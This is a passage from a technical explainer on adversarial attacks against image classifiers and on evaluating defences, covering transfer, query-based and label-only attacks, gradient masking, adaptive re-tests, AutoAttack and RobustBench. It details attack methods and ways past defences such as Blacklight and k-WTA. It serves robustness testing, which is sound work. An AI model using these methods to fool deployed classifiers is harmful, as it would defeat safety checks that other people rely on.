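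Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to the similarity of the functions that different networks learn from the same task. The linear three-pixel classifier, with gradient (2, −1, 0.5) and score 0.3, shows that an imperfect substitute can still work, though it may need a larger budget. Suppose a substitute has learned the weights (1.7, −1.3, 0.2). Their signs match the target's, so a sign step of 0.1 computed on the substitute is the same step that fools the target. If the substitute had the wrong sign for the third pixel, a step of 0.1 would lower the target's score by only 0.25 and fail, but a step of 0.13 would lower it by 0.325 and succeed.

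Two later methods are meant to stop the attack from fitting the substitute too closely. The momentum iterative method adds momentum to the basic iterative method, which keeps its steps in a more consistent direction. The diverse inputs method computes each gradient on a randomly resized and padded copy of the image, which favours changes that do not depend on the exact position of each pixel. Dong, Fu and colleagues compared these methods with other attacks in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, using an ordinary ResNet-56, a CNN with 92.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The middle column gives accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the last gives the median size of the smallest change that caused an error.

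| Attack | Robust accuracy | Median ℓ∞ change |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method, white-box | 0.0% | 0.002 |
| Basic iterative method, transfer | 70.3% | 0.049 |
| Momentum, transfer | 71.5% | 0.052 |
| Diverse inputs, transfer | 73.3% | 0.052 |
| NES, using probabilities | 0.0% | 0.004 |

The best transfer attack here made the network misclassify about 24% of the images it had classified correctly, and neither refinement improved on the plain method. This rate depends heavily on the substitute. Brendel and colleagues cite work in which attacks computed on several substitutes at once succeeded up to 100% of the time in certain settings.

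Targeted attacks are harder to transfer between networks than untargeted ones. An untargeted attack succeeds on two networks if both misclassify the image, even if they assign it to different wrong classes. A targeted attack succeeds on both only if they assign the image to the same chosen class. Chitic, Topal and Leprévost (2022), in *Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Two Adversarial Attacks*, made 874 targeted adversarial images against ten ImageNet CNNs and found that transfer between the networks was extremely low. They concluded that the part of the change that pointed to the target class was specific to the output layers of the attacked network. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark that usually uses ResNet-50 as the substitute, allows 10 iterations for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

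Newer attacks may have narrowed this gap. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports targeted success above 93% on every ImageNet CNN it attacked, with an average of 2.12 queries per image on DenseNet-169. Two queries allow almost no searching, so nearly all the attack's information about how to change the image must come from elsewhere. The attack's inventors made these measurements themselves. In the same paper, a rival method had a slightly higher untargeted success rate on a CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 (98.9% against 97.8%), though it used about three times as many queries.

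### Estimating a gradient from probabilities

If the target returns probabilities, the tester can compute a loss and measure how it responds to small changes. The central-difference estimate for pixel value $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $h$ is a small number and $e_i$ is an image with a 1 at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. On the three-pixel classifier, raising $a$ by 0.01 gives a score of 0.32 and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.28. The difference divided by 0.02 is 2, the correct rate of change for the score.

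A 224 × 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. At two queries per value, one full gradient needs 301,056 queries, and ten steps of PGD would need about three million. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) mentions that Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute at the time. At that rate, a single gradient would take 2 hours and 47 minutes.

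An attack called ZOO estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time in this way and feeds the estimates to the Carlini-Wagner attack. NES, the last attack in the table above, avoids going through the coordinates. It changes all pixel values at once along random directions $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and averages the results:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{L(x+\sigma u_j) - L(x-\sigma u_j)}{2\sigma}\,u_j.$$

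Each fraction measures the slope along one random direction, so the average is weighted towards directions that raise the loss and away from those that lower it. With 50 directions, each step takes 100 queries. The estimate is very noisy (on an ImageNet-sized image, its cosine similarity with the true gradient would be about 0.02), but the small gains from many steps add up. After the attack, the undefended ResNet-56 classified no image correctly.

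### The Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradient estimates. It makes a random change to the image and keeps the change only if it helps. It does much better than blind guessing because of the kinds of changes it tries.

The ℓ∞ version begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, each colour channel moves up or down by the full budget $\varepsilon$ at random. The attack then repeats the following steps:

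1. It picks a square at a random position. On a 224 × 224 image the first squares have sides of 50 pixels, or 5% of the area.
2. For each colour channel it picks a sign at random and sets the change throughout the square to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, apart from any clipping needed to keep pixel values valid.
3. It queries the network and computes the margin between the score of the correct class and the highest other score.
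4. It keeps the new square if the margin has shrunk, and stops once the label is wrong.

The area of the squares halves on a fixed schedule, after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 iterations and four more times after that, so their sides are 3 pixels long by the end of a 10,000-query run. The later, smaller squares refine the coarse changes made by the earlier ones.

The square shape suits convolutional filters. A filter responds most strongly when the change covers its whole window, and a square contains more complete windows than any other rectangle of the same area. For 36 changed pixels, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 complete 3 × 3 windows, a 3 × 12 strip contains 10, and a 2 × 18 strip contains none. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on an ordinary ResNet-50. The attack needed 401 queries on average when it changed scattered pixels with independent signs, 153 when it changed squares with independent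 signs, and 73 when it changed squares with one sign per colour channel.

They attacked three ordinarily trained ImageNet CNNs on 1,000 images with a budget of 0.05, or nearly 13/255, and a limit of 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the share of images on which the attack failed, followed by the average number of queries when it succeeded.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
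| Bandits (estimates gradients) | 3.4%, 957 | 1.4%, 727 | 2.0%, 394 |
| SignHunter (estimates gradient signs) | 1.0%, 471 | 0.1%, 129 | 0.3%, 95 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197 | 0.0%, 73 | 0.0%, 31 |

On VGG-16 the median was one query, so the opening stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images. Attacking within an ℓ2 budget of 5 was harder. The Square Attack failed on 7.1% of images for Inception v3 and on less than 1% for the other two networks, with average query counts between 377 and 1,100.

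Seven years later, the Square Attack is still hard to beat on average. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) presents an attack that needs more queries on the average ImageNet image but far fewer on the hardest 5%. Its median query count is also much lower on a vision transformer, a design that does not rely on convolutions, where the Square Attack's initial stripes are less effective.

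Query averages from different papers are often not comparable. Andriushchenko and colleagues average over successful attacks only. *STROKE* (2026), which describes an attack that covers 1% or 2% of the image, also includes failures and counts each as if it had used the full query limit. Suppose an attack succeeds on 90 of 100 images with 100 queries each and fails on the other ten at a limit of 10,000. Its average is 100 queries by the first rule and 1,090 by the second.

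### Evolutionary search and the one-pixel attack

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) changes a single pixel by any amount. This is an ℓ0 budget of three values, all at the same position. The attack uses differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions. Each candidate is a list of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour. The search starts with 400 random candidates and makes 400 children in each generation by combining the numbers of randomly chosen candidates. A child replaces its parent only if it comes closer to the goal, for example by giving the target class a higher probability. The search runs for at most 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries.

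The best-known figures from this paper are success rates of 64% to 73% on three CIFAR-10 networks. Those experiments used a version of the test set from the competition site Kaggle, which includes blurred, rotated and otherwise damaged pictures, and Su and colleagues did not exclude pictures that the networks already got wrong. On correctly classified pictures from the original test set, changing one pixel fooled an all-convolutional network on 22.6% of images, VGG-16 on 31.4% and a design called Network in Network on 35.2%. On AlexNet, tested with 150 ImageNet pictures, the success rate was 16%. The attack used an average of between 12,400 and 25,600 queries per image in the Kaggle and ImageNet experiments. This is far more than the Square Attack used, but the one-pixel attack was much more restricted in where it could change the image.

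Chitic and colleagues compared another black-box evolutionary search with a white-box attack, five steps of the basic iterative method. The search started from identical copies of a picture, then mutated and recombined them to raise the probability of a target class. Both attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and each ran 1,000 times, on 100 images against ten CNNs that included ResNet, DenseNet and VGG designs. The white-box attack produced the target label every time. The probability of that label reached 0.999 in 549 of the white-box runs and 716 of the evolutionary runs. But the evolutionary search could run for up to 103,000 generations, so its higher count does not make it the better attack, and Chitic and colleagues say their aim was to compare the images rather than the attacks' performance. The evolutionary changes resembled white noise, with no bias toward fine or coarse patterns.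 The gradient-based changes were mostly coarse, did more damage to the features of the original class and transferred slightly better.

### Working from the label alone

Many services return only a label, and a small change to the image usually doesn't change it, so the tester has nothing to measure except near the boundary where the label flips. Decision-based attacks therefore start with an image that the network already gets wrong, however different it looks, and move it towards the original.

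The Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues, finds adversarial images by a random walk. An untargeted run starts from random noise, and a targeted run starts from a picture of the target class. At each step, the attack tries a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original image constant. If the label is still wrong, it tries a small move towards the original, and it rejects any move that restores the correct label. It also adjusts its step sizes. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways moves should keep the label wrong, so a much lower share means the steps are too long.

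Such an attack starts from an image that is already adversarial, so its success rate is a less useful measure than how close it brings that image to the original. On 250 ImageNet pictures, the Boundary Attack's median squared ℓ2 distance for ResNet-50 was a third larger than DeepFool's and less than half that of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The Boundary Attack used 1.2 million queries per image, which would take about 11 hours at 1,800 requests a minute, while DeepFool used 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Far fewer queries are enough if the tester only wants a change that is hard to see.

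HopSkipJump, by Chen and colleagues, uses queries more efficiently. It begins with a binary search between the original and the misclassified image. In the three-pixel example, the starting image is (0, 1, 0), which has a score of −1.6. The label is still wrong halfway and three quarters of the way to the original, but it is correct at seven eighths, so the boundary must lie between the last two points. Ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the starting distance, at an image 0.156 away from the original. The nearest adversarial image is 0.131 away, so the attack still has to find a better direction.

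To do so it makes $B$ tiny random changes $u_b$ to the boundary image and records $\phi = +1$ when the label is wrong and −1 when it is right. The estimate is

$$v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x' + \delta u_b)\,u_b,$$

where $x'$ is the boundary image and $\delta$ is the size of the test changes. Changes that lead to the wrong label count positively and the others count in reverse. The parts that run along the boundary tend to cancel, which leaves a direction pointing across it. The Boundary Attack throws its failed moves away, whereas here they carry as much information as the successful ones. HopSkipJump then moves along $v$ into the wrong-label region, halving the step if the label comes back right, and runs the binary search again. It uses 100 random changes in the first round and more in later ones.

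Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks at fixed numbers of queries. The table gives median ℓ2 distances on 1,000 CIFAR-10 and 100 ImageNet pictures.

| Network and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, untargeted | Boundary | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, untargeted | Boundary | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
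| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, targeted | Boundary | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

With 1,000 queries, the ℓ∞ version of HopSkipJump found adversarial images within 8/255 of the originals for about 70% of the CIFAR-10 images, a result that took the Boundary Attack 20,000 queries. Attacks that can't see the network's probabilities still need many more queries than those that can. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median ℓ∞ change after 1,000 queries was 0.057, while the Square Attack, which uses the probabilities, fooled the same type of network on every image it tried with changes of at most 0.05, using 73 queries on average.

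Later label-only attacks under the ℓ∞ norm search a discrete set of directions instead of estimating a continuous one. RayS changes every pixel value by the same amount, so it only has to find the sign of each change. It starts with all signs positive, flips them in ever smaller blocks and keeps a flip if the decision boundary is closer in the new direction. In the comparison in *Latent Danger Zone*, RayS succeeded on 94.4% of images against a CIFAR-100 ResNet-50, with 207 queries on average. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of the binary searches used to locate the boundary by testing two candidate directions at the same distance. If only one of them causes an error, that direction is better, and the attack doesn't need the boundary's exact position.

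Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, replaced the all-positive start with a pattern derived from the image's own frequencies, which requires no queries. They report better results than earlier label-only attacks, particularly when queries are scarce. They also cite evidence that an attack can achieve success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by getting the signs right for the top 20–30% of the gradient's entries, without recovering the whole gradient. Their attack also evaded Blacklight, a defence that tracks past queries, so a provider cannot count on Blacklight to stop it.

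### Why run a black-box attack with the weights in hand?

A tester with full access can use attacks that need less computation, but they all rely on an informative gradient. Gradient masking can make a network look robust to PGD even when it has many adversarial examples, which an attack that doesn't use the gradient can still find. Brendel and colleagues tested networks trained with defensive distillation, on which FGSM failed completely. The Boundary Attack needed changes only about 8% larger than for an ordinary network on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10.

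Andriushchenko and colleagues found a larger discrepancy on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Under an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 random starts reduced accuracy to 36.0%, while a single run of the Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. Under the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 used in training, the Square Attack with 50 restarts reduced accuracy to 88.25%, almost the same as the best white-box result at the time, 88.13%.

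Wang's (2026) defence in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* is a classifier that makes a hard choice of class partway through its computation. A tiny change to the image can therefore make the output jump, and the gradient does not predict the jump. Wang used gradients to attack two smoother substitutes, then tested the resulting images on the real classifier. He also ran the Square Attack directly on the real classifier. He reports the lowest accuracy that any of these attacks produced.

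Black-box attacks, too, can miss adversarial images. One defence in the benchmark by Dong and colleagues adds random noise inside the network, so the same image gets slightly different probabilities each time. This variation hides the small differences that NES measures. The network kept 79.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under NES, compared with 23.5% under the white-box basic iterative method.

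## How can a tester tell that an attack was strong enough?

An attack can fail because the tester chose its settings badly or because of gradient masking, in which the network's gradient doesn't lead towards the adversarial examples that exist. Masking can mislead even careful developers, who run a respected attack with its usual settings, see it fail and report that the network is robust.

The three-pixel classifier can show the same problem. Suppose its developer tries to remove small changes by rounding every pixel value to the nearest tenth before computing the score. The original image, (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), still scores 0.3, but the score is now constant almost everywhere. Its gradient is therefore zero, and both FGSM and the basic iterative method leave the image unchanged, so the classifier looks perfectly robust. Yet the image (0.44, 0.46, 0.54) rounds to (0.4, 0.5, 0.5), which scores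 −0.05 and gets the wrong label. Rounding has reduced the smallest harmful ℓ∞ change from 0.086 to just above 0.05, making the classifier easier to fool even though both attacks now fail.

### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design. They distinguished three kinds:

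- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. The cause may be an operation with no useful derivative, such as the rounding above, or a numerical problem like the one that overconfident networks cause with cross-entropy.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the image or the network. A gradient computed from one random draw is a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times over, feeding each output back in as input. The whole loop behaves like one extremely deep network, and the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows out of control on its way back through it.

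Their remedy for shattered gradients is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the forward pass through the real network, including the troublesome operation, but replaces that operation with a smooth substitute on the backward pass. If a preprocessing step $r$ returns something close to its input, the substitute can simply be the identity function, which gives

$$\nabla_x f(r(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=r(\hat{x})}.$$

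For the rounded classifier, this means computing the score with rounding and the gradient as if there were no rounding. The gradient is again (2, −1, 0.5), and a sign step of 0.06 produces the adversarial image given above. The substitute gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both passes worked far less well, and in one case not at all.

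They attacked randomised defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws. They attacked defences that contain a loop either by using BPDA or by rewriting the problem in terms of a different variable, so that the gradient no longer had to pass through the loop.

They then re-tested nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, under the threat model that each defence's developers had chosen. The table shows four of the seven.

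| Defence | Images | Accuracy its developers reported | Accuracy after the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

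Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers knew that ordinary gradients would not work on such codes, so they designed their own attack and also used it for adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues attacked the trained network by replacing each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp on the backward pass. Accuracy under their attack was 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding, because the network had learned to resist only the weak attack used in its training.

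Athalye and colleagues also re-tested two defences that did not obfuscate gradients, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it, and could not lower the accuracy claimed for either. Since then, the published accuracy under attack of the CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues has dropped by only about two points, from 45.8% to the 44.04% now listed on RobustBench.

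### Adaptive tests can be weak too

An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defence under test. Carlini and colleagues argue that non-adaptive attacks are of very limited use, because researchers have tuned the standard attacks and their default settings only against earlier defences. They ask developers to try as hard as they can to break their own defence once it is finished.

Developers took up at least part of this advice. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. They had picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure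 rate for the whole field. But they reported every defence they had initially selected, and all the developers who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

Many of the original tests had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without reconsidering whether it suited the new one. Others had left out whole families of attack, as happened with the defence k-winners-take-all (k-WTA). It keeps only the largest values in each layer, for instance the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, which makes the output jump. Its developers intended these jumps to make the gradient useless. They tested it with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with transfer attacks, but not with attacks that query the network directly.

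Tramèr and colleagues started with 400 steps of PGD, but the loss fluctuated wildly and successes seemed to come by chance. They plotted the loss near an image and saw plateaus separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1% of the pixel range. Because the slope of one plateau gives no information about the next, they estimated an average slope over the surrounding region from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, and repeated this for 100 steps. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with k-WTA from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, much lower than adversarial training alone would have achieved.

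Another of the thirteen tried to detect adversarial images instead of classifying them correctly. It added noise to each image and rejected the image if the logits changed too much. Its developers claimed to detect 71.4% of adversarial images. Tramèr and colleagues observed that the detector was picking up habits of particular attacks. PGD produces images with unusually high confidence, while the Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the boundary, where noise easily changes the label. They instead minimised

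$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

where $z(x_t)$ is the set of logits for a genuine image of another class. An image with ordinary-looking logits gave the detector little to notice, and it caught 17% of the attacks, or 10% in a more elaborate version. Once the attack also averaged this objective over the noise, the detector caught none.

A third defence, a classifier built from several generative networks, lost more than half its accuracy on MNIST when tested with a few thousand random trials. The loss came from the classifier's own random sampling rather than from sensitivity to noise. The classifier gave the wrong label 5% to 10% of the time even when it received the same unaltered picture repeatedly. At a 5% error rate, an attacker who submits that picture 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong label.

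All these attacks used known techniques, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that developers needed a better method of testing more than they needed new tools. They also made the stronger claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defenses.

### Signs of a failed attack

Some relationships between attack results should hold for any classifier, so a tester can recognise a faulty attack without having a better one. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs, most of which follow from simple logic. Carlini and colleagues later devoted about half of their guide to a checklist of common errors.

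Accuracy must fall to zero if the budget is large enough. An ℓ∞ budget of 1 lets the tester replace the picture with any other picture, including a genuine photograph of another class. Even at 0.5, the tester can turn every picture into the same flat grey, which the classifier can label correctly for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. An attack that leaves accuracy high at such budgets has missed adversarial examples that must exist. Every change allowed by a small budget is also allowed by a larger one, so success should rise as the budget grows, and the search is faulty if it stays level.

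Iterated attacks should succeed more often than single-step ones, since they can correct their direction at each step. If FGSM, a single-step attack, succeeds more often than PGD, an iterated one, PGD has probably become stuck at a local maximum. Random sampling should not do better than a gradient attack either. If 100,000 random points within the budget include an error on an image where the gradient attack found none, the gradient is misleading.

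White-box attacks should also beat black-box ones, because a tester who has the weights can always ignore them and run the black-box attack. The original evaluation of thermometer encoding failed this check. Its white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial images transferred from another network reduced it to 67%.

If an attack is strong enough, adding more steps or restarts should not lower accuracy further. If accuracy is still falling when the attack stops, the result depends on how long the tester ran the attack as well as on the network's robustness. Tramèr and colleagues criticized the short attacks on k-WTA for this reason, and noted that repeating an attack can often lower accuracy by 10% or more. Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 iterations.

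An attack can pass every check and still be too weak, and Athalye and colleagues concede that their signs may not catch every case of masking. In a more direct check, the tester plants adversarial examples for the attack to find. The tester resets the network's last layer and retrains it so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack on this modified network. If the attack fails on an image, it has missed an adversarial example that is known to exist.

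### AutoAttack

Adaptive testing makes defences harder to compare. If each developer designs a separate attack, the gap between two published accuracies reflects the testers' skill as well as the networks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples and complained that it was often unclear which defences really helped. An earlier website had relied entirely on outsiders to submit their own re-tests, and too few did. Croce and colleagues therefore set up a public leaderboard with one standard attack, which they run themselves on every network submitted with its weights.

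Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). AutoAttack runs four attacks in order: Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, the targeted version of FAB and the gradient-free Square Attack.

Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier attacks, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. Averaging the attacks' results instead could overstate robustness, because different attacks can break different images. If two attacks each break a different 50 of 100 images, the average robust accuracy is 50%, but the true figure is zero. The sequence also saves computation on weak networks. In tests by Scionis and colleagues under the ℓ∞ norm, AutoAttack used as few as 192 passes per image on a network that failed almost immediately and as many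 as 6,691 on a robust one.

AutoAttack has no settings for the tester to get wrong, but it is reliable only on certain kinds of network. The leaderboard therefore excludes networks whose gradient is generally zero, networks that make random choices and networks that run an optimisation loop for each image. These exclusions correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradient. Croce and colleagues accept that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard against unusual designs, and say they would relax the rules if someone found a reliable standard test for such designs.

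Some networks that satisfy the rules still get too high a score, so RobustBench also accepts results from other attacks and ranks each network by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. The largest corrections on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255 are these:

| Network | AutoAttack | Best known | What lowered the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on a WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
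| MeanSparse, on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | transfer from the network it was built on |
| k-winners-take-all, DenseNet-121 | 18.50% | 7.40% | 30 restarts of the Square Attack |

MeanSparse makes the internal features of an already trained network sparser by adding an operation to it. The larger MeanSparse network would rank first in the table by AutoAttack's figure, but it ranks second by its corrected figure, behind a network with 73.71%. The Neural ODE network drops from fifth to sixteenth when its figure is corrected.

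Corrections of this size are rare. Only five of the 99 entries have a best-known accuracy more than 0.2 points below AutoAttack's. But perhaps nobody has tried hard to break some of the uncorrected entries, so this count doesn't measure how often AutoAttack is wrong.

The k-WTA network also led Croce and colleagues to add a warning flag. Its developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and more than ten points of the reduction came from the Square Attack, which ran after the gradient-based attacks. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever the Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points, or 20 images out of 10,000. This automates the check that white-box attacks should beat black-box ones. A warning means the score may be too high and the network needs an adaptive test. The absence of a warning is weaker evidence, because images that all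 four attacks miss don't trigger the flag. The two MeanSparse entries appear to have no warning.

### A defence that withstood AutoAttack

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise to them and passes the stack through a CNN. Small classifiers attached to many of the network's layers each produce a set of logits, which a rule called CrossMax combines. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest remaining value across the layers, and then uses each class's third-highest value as its score. A single fooled layer should therefore have little influence on the label.

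The defence needed no adversarial training and had a reported clean accuracy above 90% on CIFAR-10. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. When they started from a blank image and followed the gradient towards "cat", catlike features appeared. Robust networks often have gradients that produce recognisable pictures, so this result seemed to rule out masking.

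Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and looked for masking before trying to break it. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes. Most disappeared when they fixed the random choices, which suggested that the randomness was hiding a smoother function. The original attack also passed the planted-example check only 60% of the time.

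Their own attack was mostly PGD. The most important change was to compute adversarial images on a copy of the network that averaged the logits instead of using CrossMax, and then try those images on the real network. They also averaged gradients over the random choices, took more steps and switched from cross-entropy to a margin loss. The table gives accuracy at 8/255, and each PGD row adds to the attack in the row above it.

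| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + transfer from the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this with a similar attack based on Auto-PGD brought the final figures to 10.9% and 13.6%. These come from only 100 images per collection, so each could be off by several points, but the drop on CIFAR-10 was much larger, at about 50 points. Some of the successful changes did resemble features of the new class, so the recognisable gradients were real, but they were not evidence of robustness.

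In the first version of the re-test, each stage of the attack limited its changes relative to the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the permitted size. Fort found the error. Zhang and colleagues corrected it and withdrew the affected claims. They now recommend saving the adversarial images to disk and checking them with a separate program that doesn't rely on the attack's code.

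The same paper says that every empirical defence not based on adversarial training has eventually failed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes much the same cycle two years later. It says that adversarial training still holds up but scales poorly and does not protect against other kinds of attack.

### Testing the attacks themselves

Two implementations of the same attack may differ in strength. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports results from AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine networks using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. AttackBench sets the same limit on forward and backward passes for every attack. It also keeps the smallest change that fooled the network during a run, whereas many libraries return only the last one.

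AttackBench scores an attack by how close it comes to the best result of all the attacks together. For each image, it takes the smallest harmful change that any of them found. These distances form the attack frontier, a robustness curve at least as low as any single attack's. The attack optimality index, in the notation of Scionis and colleagues, is

$$\mathrm{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A_{*}},$$

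where $\rho(0)$ is the clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and $A_a$ and $A_*$ are the areas under the attack's curve and the frontier up to that budget. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1, and one that never succeeds scores 0.

Suppose five images have frontier distances of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12 steps of 1/255. The area under the frontier equals the average distance, which is 4.4. An attack that finds distances of 0, 2, 3, 9 and 12 has an area of 5.2. Clean accuracy is 0.8 and the frontier reaches zero at 12 steps, and their product is 9.6. The index is therefore (9.6 − 5.2)/(9.6 − 4.4), or 85%.

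On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues say that such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A developer who used the weaker version could report much higher robustness for a network, even if the test was designed correctly. Some implementations also crashed or mishandled class labels.

DDN was among the four best attacks in this comparison but received no passes in the ℓ2 mixture that Scionis and colleagues assembled. The index measures distance from the best attack in the pool rather than from the true smallest change, so all the attacks can score well if they all miss the same adversarial examples.

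### One budget or the whole curve

AutoAttack, as RobustBench uses it, tests each network at a single budget. Scionis and colleagues repeated AutoAttack at ten budgets and found large changes in ranking. Under ℓ2, for example, 17 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places. A change in ranking does not make the score at the reference budget wrong, and the problem varies between norms. Under ℓ∞, they found only one pair of networks whose curves crossed beyond the reference budget.

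Scionis and colleagues propose ranking networks by the area under the whole curve. For each image, they find the smallest harmful change on every network in the pool and take the largest of these distances, which gives a defence frontier. A network's defence optimality index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under this frontier. Suppose the distances for five images are 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12 steps on one network and 2, 2, 2, 5 and 5 on another. The best distances are 2, 2, 3, 6 and 12, which add up to 25, so the indices are 22/25 (88%) and 16/25 (64%). Yet at a budget of 1.5 steps, the second network withstands every attack, while the first fails on two images. The index gives a stable ranking but can hide the crossing of the curves that made a single budget misleading, and the researchers advise looking at the curves as well.

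Their mixture of attacks also provides a check on AutoAttack. On thirteen networks that they had not used to assemble it, a run of 12,000 passes under ℓ2 lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. On one ImageNet network, it lowered robust accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was better by 0.2 points. AutoAttack's figures at the standard ℓ∞ budgets therefore look close to the best that current gradient attacks can achieve on networks of this kind, though this comparison does not show whether the same is true for networks that mask their gradients.

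Other researchers have tried to automate more of the tester's work. Scionis and colleagues mention Adaptive-AA, which tunes AutoAttack's settings, and AutoAE, which sets how many iterations each attack gets. These tools address poor settings and wasted computation, but the attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" depended on discovering that CrossMax was the part to remove.

A tester comparing two networks may not need the strongest attack. More computation can only lower a measured robustness curve, so if a new network's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established network's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new network without running more passes. If the new curve is above, the tester has to continue the attack, because further passes may still lower it.

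## How often do ordinarily trained convolutional networks fail?

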